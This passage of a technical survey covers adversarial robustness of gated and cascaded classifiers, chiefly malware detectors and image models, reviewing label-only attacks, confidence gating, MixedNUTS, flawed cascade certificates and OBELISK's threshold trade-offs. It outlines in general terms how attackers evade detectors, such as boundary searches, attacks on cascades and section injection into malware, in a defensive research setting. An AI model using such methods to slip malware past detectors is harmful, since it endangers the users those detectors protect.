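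The proof also requires a true distance, one that is the same in both directions and never longer than a route through a third point. Many attacks on malware detectors do not meet this requirement. Suppose an attacker can add content to a file but cannot remove any. To recover the original from the altered file, the slow classifier would have to search among files with content removed. Some of those would lack the malicious code, and the detector could correctly accept them as benign. Since the attacker could never have produced them from the original, the detector's robustness does not constrain their labels, and the proof fails at step 2. The theorem therefore does not limit defences that exploit the direction of a change, such as monotonic classifiers whose scores cannot fall when content is added.

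## When gating holds up, and what can be guaranteed

Most attacks that defeated uncertainty scores used gradients from the model itself or from a substitute. An attacker who can only submit inputs and read the labels has to search for the decision boundary, and will submit inputs on which the model is uncertain along the way. Gating also works better when the model whose confidence decides where inputs go is robust, because the attacker then has to change that model's answer by a wide margin. Experiments on images support both ideas, and there is a proof of the second. But proofs about the separate models don't automatically apply to the combined system, and one popular kind of cascade gave false guarantees for this reason.

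### An attacker who sees only labels

Zimmer, Andreina and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the Gap*, studied attacks that receive only the most likely label for each image they submit. To disguise a picture of a cat, such an attack starts from an image that the model already labels as something else, such as a bird. It then repeats three steps:

1. Blend the two images, and use binary search to find the blend at which the label changes.
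2. Try small variations around that point to learn how the boundary runs.
3. Move to a misclassified image that is closer to the original cat.

After thousands of queries, the result should look like the cat and still get the wrong label.

The defence makes the labels near the boundary unreliable. Let f be the ordinary classifier, f_D the same classifier with a defence switched on, and c a confidence threshold. The system's answer is

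F(x) = f_D(x) if max p_i(x) < c, and F(x) = f(x) otherwise.

This gate uses the top-class probability, but its fallback is the same network rather than a second model with different features. The network is applied to a copy of the image altered by random noise, random cropping or JPEG compression. These alterations disrupt the attacker's search but also make the network less accurate. The gate is meant to avoid this loss on ordinary images, whereas other gates are meant to save computing time.

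This is possible only if ordinary images get high confidence. Training encourages this by pushing a network towards giving the correct class all of the probability. According to the longer 2023 version of *Closing the Gap*, 90% of correctly classified CIFAR-10 images had a confidence above 0.9, and 80% of those from CIFAR-100 and ImageNet had a confidence above 0.5.

The attacker's blends have to pass through a region where the network's confidence is low. In one example, the network gave the original cat a probability of 0.977. At the fifteenth step of the search, the blend had a probability of 0.441 for "bird" and 0.440 for "cat". Zimmer and colleagues prove that confidence is at most 1/2 where the label changes, assuming that the probabilities follow S-shaped curves along the blend. The same bound follows more simply if we assume only that the probabilities are continuous, because the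 two most likely classes are then tied at the boundary, and two equal probabilities cannot both be more than 1/2.

The limit applies only at the boundary, although the paper states it for the whole search. For example, the fifth and eighth blends of the cat still had confidences of 0.690 and 0.571. A malware detector also needs a threshold above 0.5. With only two classes, its confidence never drops below 0.5, so a threshold of 0.5 would never switch the defence on.

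### Results on three image collections

Zimmer and colleagues tested two attacks. PopSkipJump is a version of HopSkipJump designed for models that give randomised answers. SurFree uses the geometry of the decision boundary and is designed for models that always give the same answer to the same input. Both attacks had 20,000 queries per image, or 40,000 on ImageNet. The table gives CIFAR-10 results, with accuracy on ordinary images first and robust accuracy second.

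| Confidence threshold c | Random noise against PopSkipJump | JPEG compression against SurFree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (defence never on) | 95% / 47% | 95% / 21% |
| 0.5 | 95% / 44% | 95% / 52% |
| 0.8 | 94% / 59% | 94% / 67% |
| 0.97 | 87% / 64% | 92% / 83% |
| 0.99 | 83% / 71% | 92% / 65% |
| 1 (defence always on) | 82% / 71% | 92% / 73% |

Applying noise to every image raises robust accuracy by 24 points but lowers ordinary accuracy by 13. Gating with a threshold of 0.8 gives half that gain and lowers ordinary accuracy by only one point. On CIFAR-100, randomly cropping every image gave 43% robust accuracy and 34% ordinary accuracy. A gated version with milder cropping had the same robust accuracy and 53% ordinary accuracy.

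On ImageNet, PopSkipJump failed on 97% of images even without a defence, so a defence could add almost nothing. Strong noise on every image lowered robust accuracy to 91%. Zimmer and colleagues explain that with so many classes, noise easily flips the label, and any wrong label counts as a success for this attack. Against SurFree, robust accuracy was only 61% without a defence. Compressing every image with JPEG raised it to 72%. Compressing only when confidence was below 0.3 raised it to 82% and also gave higher ordinary accuracy (80% against 76%).

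The robust accuracy figures are rough because each comes from only 100 images. With c = 0 the defence never runs, so the noise and cropping series for PopSkipJump on CIFAR-10 tested the same system at that setting, yet they gave 47% and 41%. The gains of 8 or 9 points that the paper reports against this attack are therefore hard to distinguish from chance, especially since they are the best of many settings. The SurFree results on CIFAR-100 vary even more. With light JPEG compression, robust accuracy was 51% at a threshold of 0.8, 94% at 0.9 and 49% at 0.99, which suggests that SurFree sometimes fails for reasons unrelated to the threshold. The gains in ordinary accuracy are much more reliable because they come from the full test sets.

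Adversarial training also did far better against PopSkipJump. At an ordinary accuracy of about 91%, an adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of 83%, compared with 43% for the gated defence. Against SurFree, the gated defence did better, with 84% compared with 76% for adversarial training. Gating is easier to add to an existing model because it needs no training.

### White-box and transfer attacks

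The argument covers only the attacker's search, not the image it produces. Wherever confidence is at least c, F(x) equals f(x), the undefended network's output. An attacker with the model's gradients can search directly for an image that the network misclassifies with high confidence, without querying the system.

Such images are easy to find. Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with twenty gradient steps. The network classified 0.10% of the altered images correctly, and the probability it gave its wrong label exceeded that of the next most likely label by 0.998 on average, so at least three-quarters of the images would pass a gate with a threshold of 0.99. Zimmer and colleagues calibrate their networks, which lowers such extreme confidences for both altered and ordinary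 images.

A transfer attack can get around the defence too, because the whole search takes place on the substitute model.

The argument is weaker for malware, even when the attacker sees only labels. An attacker can blend two images in any proportion, but can't blend ransomware with a text editor that way and get a working program. Attackers instead add content in blocks, and one large block might take a file from confidently malicious to confidently benign in a single query. If the detector returns scores, the attacker can also see which changes lead into the uncertain region and avoid them. Zimmer and colleagues therefore recommend their method mainly against attackers who see only labels. Neither of the attacks they tested took the gate into account. An attacker who knew about it could submit the same image several times, take changing labels as a sign that a randomised defence was active,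 and search elsewhere.

This kind of gate therefore works best in an online service that returns only labels and for which attackers cannot build a good substitute model.

### Letting the robust model's confidence decide

Bai and colleagues combine two networks that do the same task. The standard classifier g is very accurate on ordinary images but has almost no resistance to attack. The robust classifier h comes from adversarial training and is less accurate. The mixture averages their probabilities for each class i:

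p_i(x) = (1 − α) · g_i(x) + α · h_i(x)

Trust-Raw Override uses the same form of formula, but its second model had no proven robustness. Here the robust model gets at least half of the weight, and the mixture works because of how that model's confidence varies. The next table gives the average lead of the most likely class over the runner-up on CIFAR-10, with and without the twenty-step attack.

| Classifier | Right, ordinary image | Wrong, ordinary image | Right, attacked image | Wrong, attacked image |
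|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.982 | 0.698 | 0.602 | 0.998 |
| Robust | 0.854 | 0.434 | 0.768 | 0.635 |

The standard classifier is most confident when an attack has fooled it. The robust classifier's top class has a larger lead over the runner-up when it is right than when it is wrong, on both attacked and ordinary images.

Suppose that α is 0.6, the two classifiers disagree, and only their two preferred classes matter. On an ordinary image that the robust classifier gets wrong, it gives the wrong class a lead of 0.6 × 0.434 = 0.26. The standard classifier gives the correct class a larger lead of 0.4 × 0.982 = 0.39, so the correct class wins. On an attacked image, the robust classifier gives the correct class a lead of 0.6 × 0.768 = 0.46, and the standard classifier gives the wrong class a lead of 0.4 × 0.998 = 0.40, so the correct class wins again. With these averages, any α between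 about 0.57 and 0.69 gives the right answer in both cases.

If the robust classifier were as confident in its mistakes as in its correct answers, it would contribute 0.6 × 0.854 = 0.51 to the wrong class in the first case, and the mixture would make the same mistake. Individual images differ from the averages, so a real mixture loses some robustness.

### A certificate for the mixture

Bai and colleagues also prove a guarantee for a fixed α of at least 1/2. Suppose that for every input within a distance r of x, the robust classifier's preferred class leads every other class by at least

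(1 − α)/α.

If the robust classifier's lead is at least (1 − α)/α on all of those inputs, the mixture gives them the robust classifier's label. The proof considers the worst case, in which the standard classifier gives a wrong class a probability of 1 and the correct class 0. This takes 1 − α from the correct class's lead in the mixture. The robust classifier adds α times its own lead, which is at least 1 − α and therefore enough to make up the loss.

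For α = 0.8, the required lead is 0.25. The table shows a case in which the robust classifier has a lead of 0.30 and an attack has completely fooled the standard classifier.

| Class | Robust classifier | Standard classifier | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct class | 0.60 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Strongest wrong class | 0.30 | 1 | 0.44 |

The mixture predicts the correct class. If the robust classifier's probabilities were 0.55 and 0.35, a lead of 0.20, the mixture would assign 0.44 to the correct class and 0.48 to the wrong one. At α = 0.5 the required lead is 1, so the guarantee is almost useless unless α is well above one half.

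The designer still has to show that the lead holds at every input within the distance r. One way is to bound how quickly the robust classifier's probabilities can change. If none of them changes by more than L per unit of distance, the guarantee holds up to

r = (α · lead + α − 1) / (2αL),

where the lead is the one at x itself. With a lead of 0.9, L = 0.5 and α = 0.8, this distance is 0.65. The robust classifier alone would have a guarantee up to 0.9, so adding the standard classifier shortens the guaranteed distance by more than a quarter.

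For a malware detector with two classes, the condition is that the robust model's score stays at 1/(2α) or above, which is 0.625 for α = 0.8. The mixture then detects a malicious file whatever the other model's score is. Against attackers who only add content, a monotonic classifier meets this condition if it gives the original file a score of 0.625 or more. Trust-Raw Override puts a weight of 0.537 on the raw model, so the raw score would have to stay above 0.93, and that paper does not show that it does.

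### Adaptive smoothing under attack

A fixed α is a compromise, since ordinary inputs would do better with a low value and attacked ones with a high value. In adaptive smoothing, a third network takes internal features from both classifiers as input and sets α for each image. Bai and colleagues prove that some choice of α for each image makes the mixture correct whenever either classifier is correct. But their construction uses the correct labels, so it doesn't show how to find that choice when the labels are unknown.

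The third network also gives the attacker a new target. If an attack can push α towards zero, the mixture becomes the undefended standard classifier. The certificate therefore holds only if the designer sets a minimum for α and uses that minimum in the formula.

Bai and colleagues therefore trained the third network on attacks designed to lower α as well as change the label. They evaluated the whole system with AutoAttack, which had access to all of the system's gradients, and with an adaptive version that was also designed to lower α.

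| System | Ordinary images | AutoAttack | Adaptive AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, robust classifier alone | 84.9% | 53.1% | no third network to attack |
| CIFAR-10, mixture | 91.5% | 42.8% | 42.7% |
| CIFAR-100, robust classifier alone | 69.2% | 37.0% | no third network to attack |
| CIFAR-100, mixture | 80.9% | 32.9% | 32.8% |

On CIFAR-100 the mixture gained almost 12 points of ordinary accuracy and lost about 4 points of robust accuracy, which is a good trade-off. On CIFAR-10 it gained less than 7 points and lost more than 10, a fifth of the robust classifier's robust accuracy. The loss was smaller with a better pair of CIFAR-10 classifiers. That mixture reached 95.2% on ordinary images and 68.1% under AutoAttack, compared with 93.3% and 70.7% for its robust classifier alone.

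The adaptive attack was hardly stronger than plain AutoAttack. The third network may really be hard to manipulate, or the extra objective may not have been a good way to attack it.

What the third network learned depended heavily on its training attacks. One version for CIFAR-100 was trained only on attacks that could not use its gradients. The mixture classified 40.0% of images correctly under that kind of attack but only 23.5% under AutoAttack, below the 37.0% of the robust classifier alone. A designer who trains a gate on a few known attacks could likewise end up with a system weaker than its fallback.

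Adaptive smoothing doesn't save any computation. Both classifiers and the third network run on every image.

### MixedNUTS

*MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) removes the third network and changes the two classifiers' confidence scores. The standard classifier's confidence is misleading under attack, so MixedNUTS discards it by giving that classifier's top class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. When the two classifiers disagree, the result then depends only on how much more probability the robust classifier gives its own top class than the standard classifier's. MixedNUTS outputs the robust classifier's label if this difference is more than (1 − α)/α, and the standard classifier's label otherwise.

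MixedNUTS also reshapes the robust classifier's outputs so that large leads grow and small ones shrink. It puts the outputs on a common scale, pushes low values towards zero and raises the rest to a power. It tries 512 combinations of the three parameters that control these steps and picks the one with the fewest confident mistakes on ordinary images, provided that enough of the attacked images the robust classifier gets right keep the required lead. The minimum is 98.5% on the CIFAR collections and 99% on ImageNet. Once the attacked images are ready, the search takes less than ten seconds on a laptop.

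The evaluation used a version of AutoAttack adapted to MixedNUTS, partly to work around the missing gradient where the standard classifier's output jumps from 0 to 1. The table compares the mixture's error rates with those of its robust classifier.

| Collection | Errors on ordinary images | Errors under attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 28.5% fewer | 4.7% more |
| CIFAR-100 | 31.7% fewer | 1.5% more |
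| ImageNet | 12.1% fewer | 2.6% more |

On CIFAR-100, ordinary accuracy rose by 7.86 points and robust accuracy fell by 0.87. Adaptive smoothing with the same two classifiers had raised ordinary accuracy by 9.99 points and lowered robust accuracy by 3.95. A simple rule based on the robust model's confidence preserved more robustness than a network trained to weight the two models.

MixedNUTS runs both classifiers on every image, which takes at least 24.79% more computation than running the robust classifier alone. If the robust classifier's top class leads every other class by more than the limit, the standard classifier cannot change the result, so a system could skip it. For the pair with the lowest overhead, skipping would save at most a fifth of the mixture's total computation.

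The result would be a gated system in the reverse of the usual order, with the robust model running first and the more accurate but vulnerable model as the fallback. To cause a confident error, an attacker would then have to fool the robust model by a wide margin. The robust model would have to run on every input, which is too slow if its features come from an emulator but practical if they are static. Whether a robust model on static features is also more confident when it is right would need testing, because all the measurements for these mixtures come from images with small changes.

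### Certified models in an uncertified cascade

A robustness certificate for a model at x is a proof that the model gives the same label to every input within a distance ε of x. It doesn't show that the label is correct. Most models can't certify many inputs, so some researchers arranged several models in a cascade. The cascade returns the label from the first model that has a certificate for the input, or from the last model if none has one. They counted the cascade as certified at an input whenever one of its models was.

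Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* that a robustness certificate for a cascade can be wrong even if every individual model's certificate is valid, because a small change to the input can change which model answers.

A made-up example with two models shows how. Each input is a single number, and the attacker can move it by up to 1. Model A answers first. It labels numbers below 2 malicious and the rest benign. Model B labels numbers below 5 malicious and the rest benign. Each model has a certificate for any input more than 1 away from its own boundary. The input 2.5 is malicious, and the attacker moves it to 3.5.

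| Input | Model A | Model B | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | benign, no certificate | malicious, certificate | malicious, supposedly certified |
| 3.5 | benign, certificate | malicious, certificate | benign, supposedly certified |

At 2.5, model A is too close to its boundary for a certificate, so the cascade uses model B's label, which is correct. At 3.5, model A has a certificate and comes first in the cascade, so the cascade uses its label, which is wrong. All three individual certificates are valid, because the certified model's label doesn't change within a distance of 1 of the certified input. The cascade's label still changes between the two inputs because it comes from a different model.

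If a detector with an uncertainty gate is confidently wrong about an input, that input never reaches the fallback, so any guarantee for the fallback doesn't apply to it.

### The cascade attack

Mangal and colleagues turned the proof into an attack. For a given input, the attack lists the members that disagree with the cascade's answer and adds the last member, which answers by default. It then tries to make one of these members decide the output. It moves the input close to the decision boundaries of all earlier members, so that they lose their certificates, and makes the chosen member confident in its wrong label. If the chosen member is the last one, it only has to give a wrong label and doesn't need to be confident.

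They ran the attack on published cascades of two to seven networks. Each row of the table is one cascade, and the best single model is the member with the highest certified accuracy.

| Collection and size of change | Best single model, certified and right | Cascade, claimed certified and right | Cascade, right under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 95.5% | 96.3% | 11.2% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 56.2% | 65.4% | 7.7% |
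| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 52.7% | 64.9% | 58.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 20.6% | 28.3% | 23.8% |

The first row shows the best-known result, in which the cascade's accuracy fell as low as 11% despite a claimed certification on 97% of inputs. The 97% comes from the paper's abstract, and the detailed results give 96.33%. The cascade improved the claimed figure by less than one percentage point and made the system far easier to attack than its best member.

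The attack did much less damage on CIFAR-10, where it broke between 3% and 18% of the supposedly certified cases, compared with 41% to 89% on MNIST. Mangal and colleagues write that a cascade's accuracy under attack is almost always lower than the certified accuracy of its best member. Their results show this for only seven of the fifteen cascades. The other eight, including all seven for CIFAR-10, stayed above that level, although a stronger attack might lower them. Cascading can therefore still help in practice, but the certified figures are wrong for all fifteen.

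The way these cascades were trained probably contributed. Each later network learned only from examples that the earlier ones could not certify, so nothing in its training made it accurate on other inputs. When the members of one MNIST cascade voted with equal weight, they classified 62% of ordinary digits correctly, compared with 99% for the best member alone. A malware fallback trained only on escalated files could have the same weakness. If an attacker raised the uncertainty of some other kind of file, that file would go to a fallback that was not trained on anything similar. Training the fallback on all kinds of files is therefore safer.

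### What a sound certificate has to cover

For cascades of certified models, a valid rule follows from the way the attack chooses its targets. It ignores any member, except the last, that already gives x the same label as the cascade. Such a member can answer for an altered input x′ only if it has a certificate there. That certificate covers everything within ε of x′, including x, so the member's label at x′ must be the one it gives x. A cascade is therefore robust at x if

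- every member gives x the same label, and
- the last member has a certificate at x.

In the example, models A and B disagree at 2.5, so the rule correctly gives no certificate. Like Tramèr's reduction, the argument requires distance to be the same in both directions. Checking the rule requires running every member of the cascade, but a developer can do that on a test set and still run the deployed cascade as usual.

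*Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) uses a similar property to analyse cascades whose members may abstain: no matter how the attacker alters an input, each member either abstains or gives the label it would have given the original. The analysis follows inputs from member to member to bound the whole cascade's error rate. This guarantee applies to the average over many inputs, not to a particular file.

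Mangal and colleagues proposed replacing cascading with a vote on the label, in which each model has a fixed weight. The result is certified if the certified votes for the winner outnumber all uncertified votes plus the certified votes for any one competitor. This is sound because only uncertified models can change their votes within the distance ε. Three models that are each certified and right on half of the inputs could in theory reach 75% by voting, if two of them were certified and right on every input in that 75%. In the experiments, voting never did better than the best single model.

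With two models, voting cannot do better. If one model has more than half the weight, the vote has a certificate exactly when that model does. If the weights are equal, both models need certificates for the same label. Voting also requires running all the models, which a gate is meant to avoid.

A certificate for an uncertainty-based gate must prove the robustness condition of the basic design, which is that the pathway the gate selects gives the right answer for every input the attacker can produce. The proof therefore has to include the gate. Suppose the threshold τ is 0.10 and a designer can prove that no allowed change moves the uncertainty by more than 0.03.

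| Uncertainty of the original file | Range under attack | What the designer must also prove |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.02 to 0.08 | the main pathway is right on every altered version |
| 0.09 | 0.06 to 0.12 | the main pathway is right wherever the gate accepts, and the fallback wherever it escalates |
| 0.15 | 0.12 to 0.18 | the fallback is right on every altered version |

In the middle row, the simplest proof is to show that both pathways are right on every version. Proving the bound of 0.03 is the difficult part. Dropout variance depends on which units are randomly switched off, so a bound on it could at best hold with high probability. A score without randomness, such as the top-class probability, is easier to bound.

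A gate can make part of the proof easier. OBELISK clears a file without emulation only if its score is at most δ, and the largest δ tested was 0.037. Suppose a designer can prove that no allowed change lowers a malicious file's score of 0.97 by more than 0.6. The score could still fall to 0.37, so a static model with a cut-off of 0.5 could miss the file, but the proof guarantees that OBELISK would send it to the emulator. To certify the whole system, the designer would also have to prove that the behavioural model detects every altered version, which would be impossible if the emulator crashed on some of them.

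A monotonic main pathway rules out such confident errors however much content an attacker adds. If a malicious file's score starts above δ, adding content can't lower it to δ, so the system either flags the file or escalates it. The guarantee doesn't cover files that start below δ or attackers who can remove features. This design may also require a lot of emulation, because a monotonic model that separates malicious from benign files as poorly as the one Gimenez and colleagues trained would probably leave many files between the two cut-offs.

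## Setting the threshold: average cost against worst-case security

The threshold determines how much emulation a gated detector does. If the gate escalates more files, the average file takes longer to process, but an attacker finds it harder to keep a malicious file from reaching the fallback. A threshold that minimises processing time on ordinary files can still leave the detector easy to evade. OBELISK, the open-source detector with two cut-offs, provides the most detailed measurements of this trade-off for malware.

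### The average cost per input

For a gated detector, the cascade formula for expected time needs one more term, for the gate itself. If r is the escalation rate, the average cost per input is

C = c_main + c_gate + r · c_fallback.

Here c_main includes both feature extraction and running the model. c_gate is almost zero if the gate uses the top-class probability, but includes several extra passes through the model if it uses dropout variance.

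The escalation rate r depends on the share π of files that are malicious: r = (1 − π) · r_benign + π · r_malicious. On most machines π is tiny, so the escalation rate for benign files determines nearly all of the average cost. A test set that is half malware will therefore give a misleading estimate of r.

In OBELISK, feature extraction takes about 0.26 seconds per file and emulation about 8.1 seconds. Each additional percentage point of files sent to emulation therefore adds about 0.081 seconds to the average time per file. Emulation accounts for more than half of that average once the escalation rate r exceeds 0.26/8.1, or about 3.2%. Below that rate, a stricter gate would save little time.

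Chatbot developers use two-stage classifiers to detect requests for dangerous help, and their computation figures fit the formula. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a first classifier that needs about a third of the second one's computation and escalates about 10% of conversations. If the second classifier uses 1 unit of computation per conversation, the average is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, and the first stage accounts for 77% of it, as the paper reports. A later version starts with a probe, a small linear model that reuses values the chatbot has already computed, so c_main is close to zero. This version escalates 5.5% of traffic and needs 3.5% of the computation of Anthropic's previous safeguards, compared with 27.8% for the version with two separate classifiers. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that it adds roughly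 1% to the chatbot's own computation. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report a similar pair that needs about one-fiftieth of the computation of running a language model on every input. They also describe a setting that uses the language model on 8% of inputs. The formula gives about one-twelfth for that setting if those inputs are of average length, so the two figures probably describe different settings.

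### The best cut-offs for ordinary traffic

Under Chow's rule, the system defers when the probability that the main model's label is wrong, 1 − max p_c, is greater than a fixed penalty α for deferring. *Faster Cascades via Speculative Decoding* (2024) derives the rule by comparing the expected losses of these two choices for a small language model that can pass work to a large one.

A fixed penalty ignores the fallback's own mistakes. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, include them. Let η₁(x) and η₂(x) be the probabilities that the first and second models are right on x, and let c be the cost of running the second model. Keeping the label costs 1 − η₁(x) on average, and deferring costs 1 − η₂(x) + c. Deferring is better when

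η₂(x) − η₁(x) > c.

The first model's confidence is a good enough guide to which inputs to send to the second model if the second model is equally accurate on all inputs. It can fail if the second model is a specialist, meaning it is more accurate on some inputs than others, if the labels are noisy, or if the inputs differ from the training data. A behavioural model is a specialist because it receives little data when a program stays idle in the sandbox.

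In malware detection, false alarms and missed malware also have different costs. As an invented example, suppose that an emulation costs 1, a false alarm 100 and a missed malicious file 1,000. Suppose also that, whatever a file's score, the emulator stage detects 60% of the malware it receives and flags 1% of benign files. The expected costs for a file that is malicious with probability p are as follows.

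| Action | Expected cost | p = 0.001 | p = 0.05 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the file | 1,000p | 1 | 50 | 500 |
| Emulate it | 2 + 399p | 2.4 | 22 | 202 |
| Flag it | 100(1 − p) | 99.9 | 95 | 50 |

The system should clear files below p = 0.0033, flag those above 0.20 and emulate the rest. With a perfect emulator, it should emulate everything between 0.001 and 0.99. A weak emulator therefore narrows the uncertain band mostly by lowering the upper cut-off, because a model that misses 40% of malware would clear too many of the probably malicious files sent to it. If the emulator is perfect and both errors are weighted equally, the calculation reduces to Chow's rule and the cut-offs take OBELISK's symmetric form, δ and 1 − δ.

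### When the attacker chooses the score

The lower cut-off of 0.0033 is right for ordinary traffic because so few files with very low scores are malicious. Among 10,000 files that score 0.002, about 20 are malware if the score is well calibrated. If attackers add just 14 files with that score, the malicious share exceeds 0.33%, and the system would do better to emulate them all. Attackers therefore have good reason to aim for scores below the cut-off. *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification* describes the same weakness in spam filters and intrusion detection, where a fixed threshold that minimises expected cost lets a rational attacker stay just below it.

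Worst-case security depends on the lowest score an attacker can give a malicious file without breaking it. If that score is at or below δ, the attacker can keep the file from reaching the emulator. The next table, again with invented numbers, assumes that attackers can get every file below the upper cut-off and that the fallback detects 60% of the attacked files it receives. The times are based on OBELISK's timings.

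| Lower cut-off δ | Ordinary files escalated | Average time | Malware that can score δ or less | Detected under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.037 | 2% | 0.42 s | 60% | 24% |
| 0.005 | 6% | 0.75 s | 35% | 39% |
| 0.0001 | 30% | 2.69 s | 20% | 48% |
| none | 95% | 7.96 s | 0% | 60% |

Lowering the cut-off from 0.037 to 0.005 raises detection by 15 percentage points and adds a third of a second to the average processing time. Removing the last cut-off raises detection by another 12 points but adds more than five seconds. A designer can plot this trade-off for a real detector by continuing an attack well after the label flips and recording the lowest score for each file. A better attack might reach lower scores, so the curve can only overstate security.

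An experiment on images shows how much worse the best rule for ordinary data can perform under attack. In *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025) studied a learned rule that assigns each CIFAR-100 image to a model or to one of three simulated experts. Their attacks changed the images slightly to mislead the rule, but the model and the experts still gave the answers they had given for the original images, so all the damage came from bad assignments.

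| Rule | No attack | General attack | Attack steering images to the weakest expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.8% | 17.2% | 13.4% |
| Trained for robustness | 67.0% | 49.8% | 64.8% |

The robust rule's training penalises large shifts in its scores when the image changes slightly. The robust rule was 5.8 points less accurate than the standard rule without an attack, but 32.6 points more accurate under the general attack. In a second task, predicting house prices, both rules had an average error of 0.17 without an attack, but attacks raised the standard rule's error to as much as 0.41 and the robust rule's to only 0.18. A malware gate would need different training, because these attacks were limited to small changes.

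### Ambiguous files and files the fallback can settle

A gate can also waste emulation on files that no second model could classify reliably. *Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition* (Peale, Devic and colleagues, 2026) splits the main model's expected loss into an irreducible part, which would remain even if the model predicted the true probability of each label, and a reducible part, which a stronger model could remove.

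Their system can keep the main model's answer, route the input to a stronger model with a penalty of α, or abstain with a penalty of β. Routing replaces the reducible loss with α, so it beats keeping the answer when the reducible loss is at least α. Abstaining beats routing when the irreducible loss is at least β − α, and it beats keeping the answer when the total loss is at least β.

For example, suppose that every file in two groups has a score of 0.5, loss is squared error, α is 0.05 and β is 0.20.

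| Group | Total loss | Irreducible | Reducible | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts are evenly split on every file | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | abstain |
| Half are clearly malicious, half clearly benign | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | route |

A gate based on the score alone would treat the two groups identically. To tell them apart, Peale and colleagues use a calibration set in which each input has several independent labels. They group inputs by predicted class and confidence, then check whether the labels disagree within single inputs or only between inputs. They prove that the resulting rule's average loss is at most Bε higher than that of the best rule based on the main model's output, where B is the largest possible loss and ε measures the error in the estimated mix of label probabilities.

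The method clearly beat routing by total uncertainty on synthetic data. On three real datasets, one of images and two of sentence pairs, it improved little on that baseline once the main model was well calibrated, because inputs with high irreducible loss usually had high reducible loss too. Some uncalibrated models did much better with the method, but Peale and colleagues attribute most of that gain to better calibration. A designer should therefore calibrate the score before trying a more elaborate method.

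The method also assumes that the second model is stronger than the first on every input, which is not true of current behavioural detectors. Jitkrittum and colleagues offer a more suitable alternative, which runs both models on labelled examples and trains a small model to predict where the second is right and the first is wrong. This needs only one label per file, and the deployed system still runs the second model only on files that the small model selects.

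Neither method addresses attacks. Both learn from ordinary files, so an attacker can alter a malicious file to fall into a group where the main model is usually right. Abstaining adds another risk if the system lets a program run whenever it has no verdict.

### The OBELISK systems

Ponte and colleagues compared 37 versions of a three-level detector. The first level has 236 signatures for known malware and a list of 2,648 hashes of known Windows system files. Many public signatures also match benign software, so the team discarded every signature that raised a false alarm on the training data. The second level is a tree model that uses EMBER features, and the third is Nebula, the neural network that classifies emulator logs.

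The versions differ in whether the tree model can clear a file by itself and in the training data for each model.

| System | Tree model can clear files | Training files for the tree model | Training logs for Nebula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | no | 100,212 | 67,611 |
| OBV1 | yes, at scores up to δ | 100,212 | 67,611 |
| OBV2 | yes, at scores up to δ | 79,319 | 67,611 |
| OBV3 | yes, at scores up to δ | 79,319 | 59,461 to 3,373, depending on δ |

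The 79,319 files are the ones the first level did not settle. In OBV3, Nebula is trained only on files in the tree model's uncertain band, so a larger δ leaves it with less training data. The team tried twelve values of δ, from 0.0001 to 0.037, for each of the three filtered designs, making 37 systems including the standard one.

Like SLIFER, the standard system sends every file it does not flag to the emulator. It has a single cut-off for flagging files at the second level, whereas the filtered systems flag a file only if it scores 1 − δ or more, a difference that matters under attack.

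### Speed and accuracy without attacks

The standard system takes at least 4 seconds per file on average. In this system, the emulator stage accounts for about 47% of the correctly classified test files. The first level settles about 13% of files, so roughly 87% need feature extraction. The formula gives

0.87 × 0.26 + 0.47 × 8.1 = 4.03 seconds,

which agrees with the measurement. (The true escalation rate is slightly different, because the 47% leaves out misclassified files.) However, only 53% of the test files are benign. On a machine where nearly all files are benign, the standard system would take more than 8 seconds per file, except for those on its list of known files.

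In the filtered systems, the first level settles 13% of files and the tree model settles about 80%. At most about 7% therefore reach the emulator, and the average time is 0.8 seconds. Ponte and colleagues describe the standard system as ten times slower than its competitors. An average of 0.4 seconds would correspond to an escalation rate of only about 2%.

Filtering the training data saves even more time. At 8.1 seconds each, 67,611 emulations take 152 hours, but 3,373 take less than 8 hours. OBV3 with the largest δ was the fastest system to train and still detected about 96% of ordinary malware at a false-positive rate of about 1%.

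Among the filtered systems, detection of ordinary malware improved as δ rose and fewer files reached the emulator. Nebula is less accurate than the tree model, so escalation often replaced a better answer with a worse one. Jitkrittum and colleagues' rule is not to defer in this situation. On ordinary files alone, a designer would choose the largest δ, since it gives the best accuracy and sends the fewest files to the emulator.

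### Four attackers and the worst case for each file

The security tests used 700 malware samples, 100 from each of seven families. Ponte and colleagues attacked them with GAMMA, injecting sections from Windows 11 files or from Chocolatey, a repository of Windows software, and with padding of 0.5 to 1.5 kilobytes. Each attack could query the model it was optimising against up to 500 times. The four attackers differed in what they knew about the target.

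| What the attacker has | Target during optimisation |
|---|---|
| Nothing from the system | a public EMBER tree model |
| The signatures | the signatures and the public model |
| The tree model | the system's own tree model |
| The signatures and the tree model | both |

None of these attackers knows δ. Those with the system's tree model choose their own cut-off, at a 1% false-positive rate on other data.

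The team counted a file as evading detection if any of the attacks available to the attacker worked on it. This is stricter than Chaudhary and Doppalpudi's measure, which averaged over attacks.

By this measure, the standard system was the most robust against almost every attacker and tied for first against the one who had only the tree model. OBV1 and OBV2 came next, with their best results at intermediate values of δ (0.003 and 0.005). OBV3 was the least robust design. Its best version also had a δ of 0.003, and its detection rate was on average less than 10% below the standard system's.

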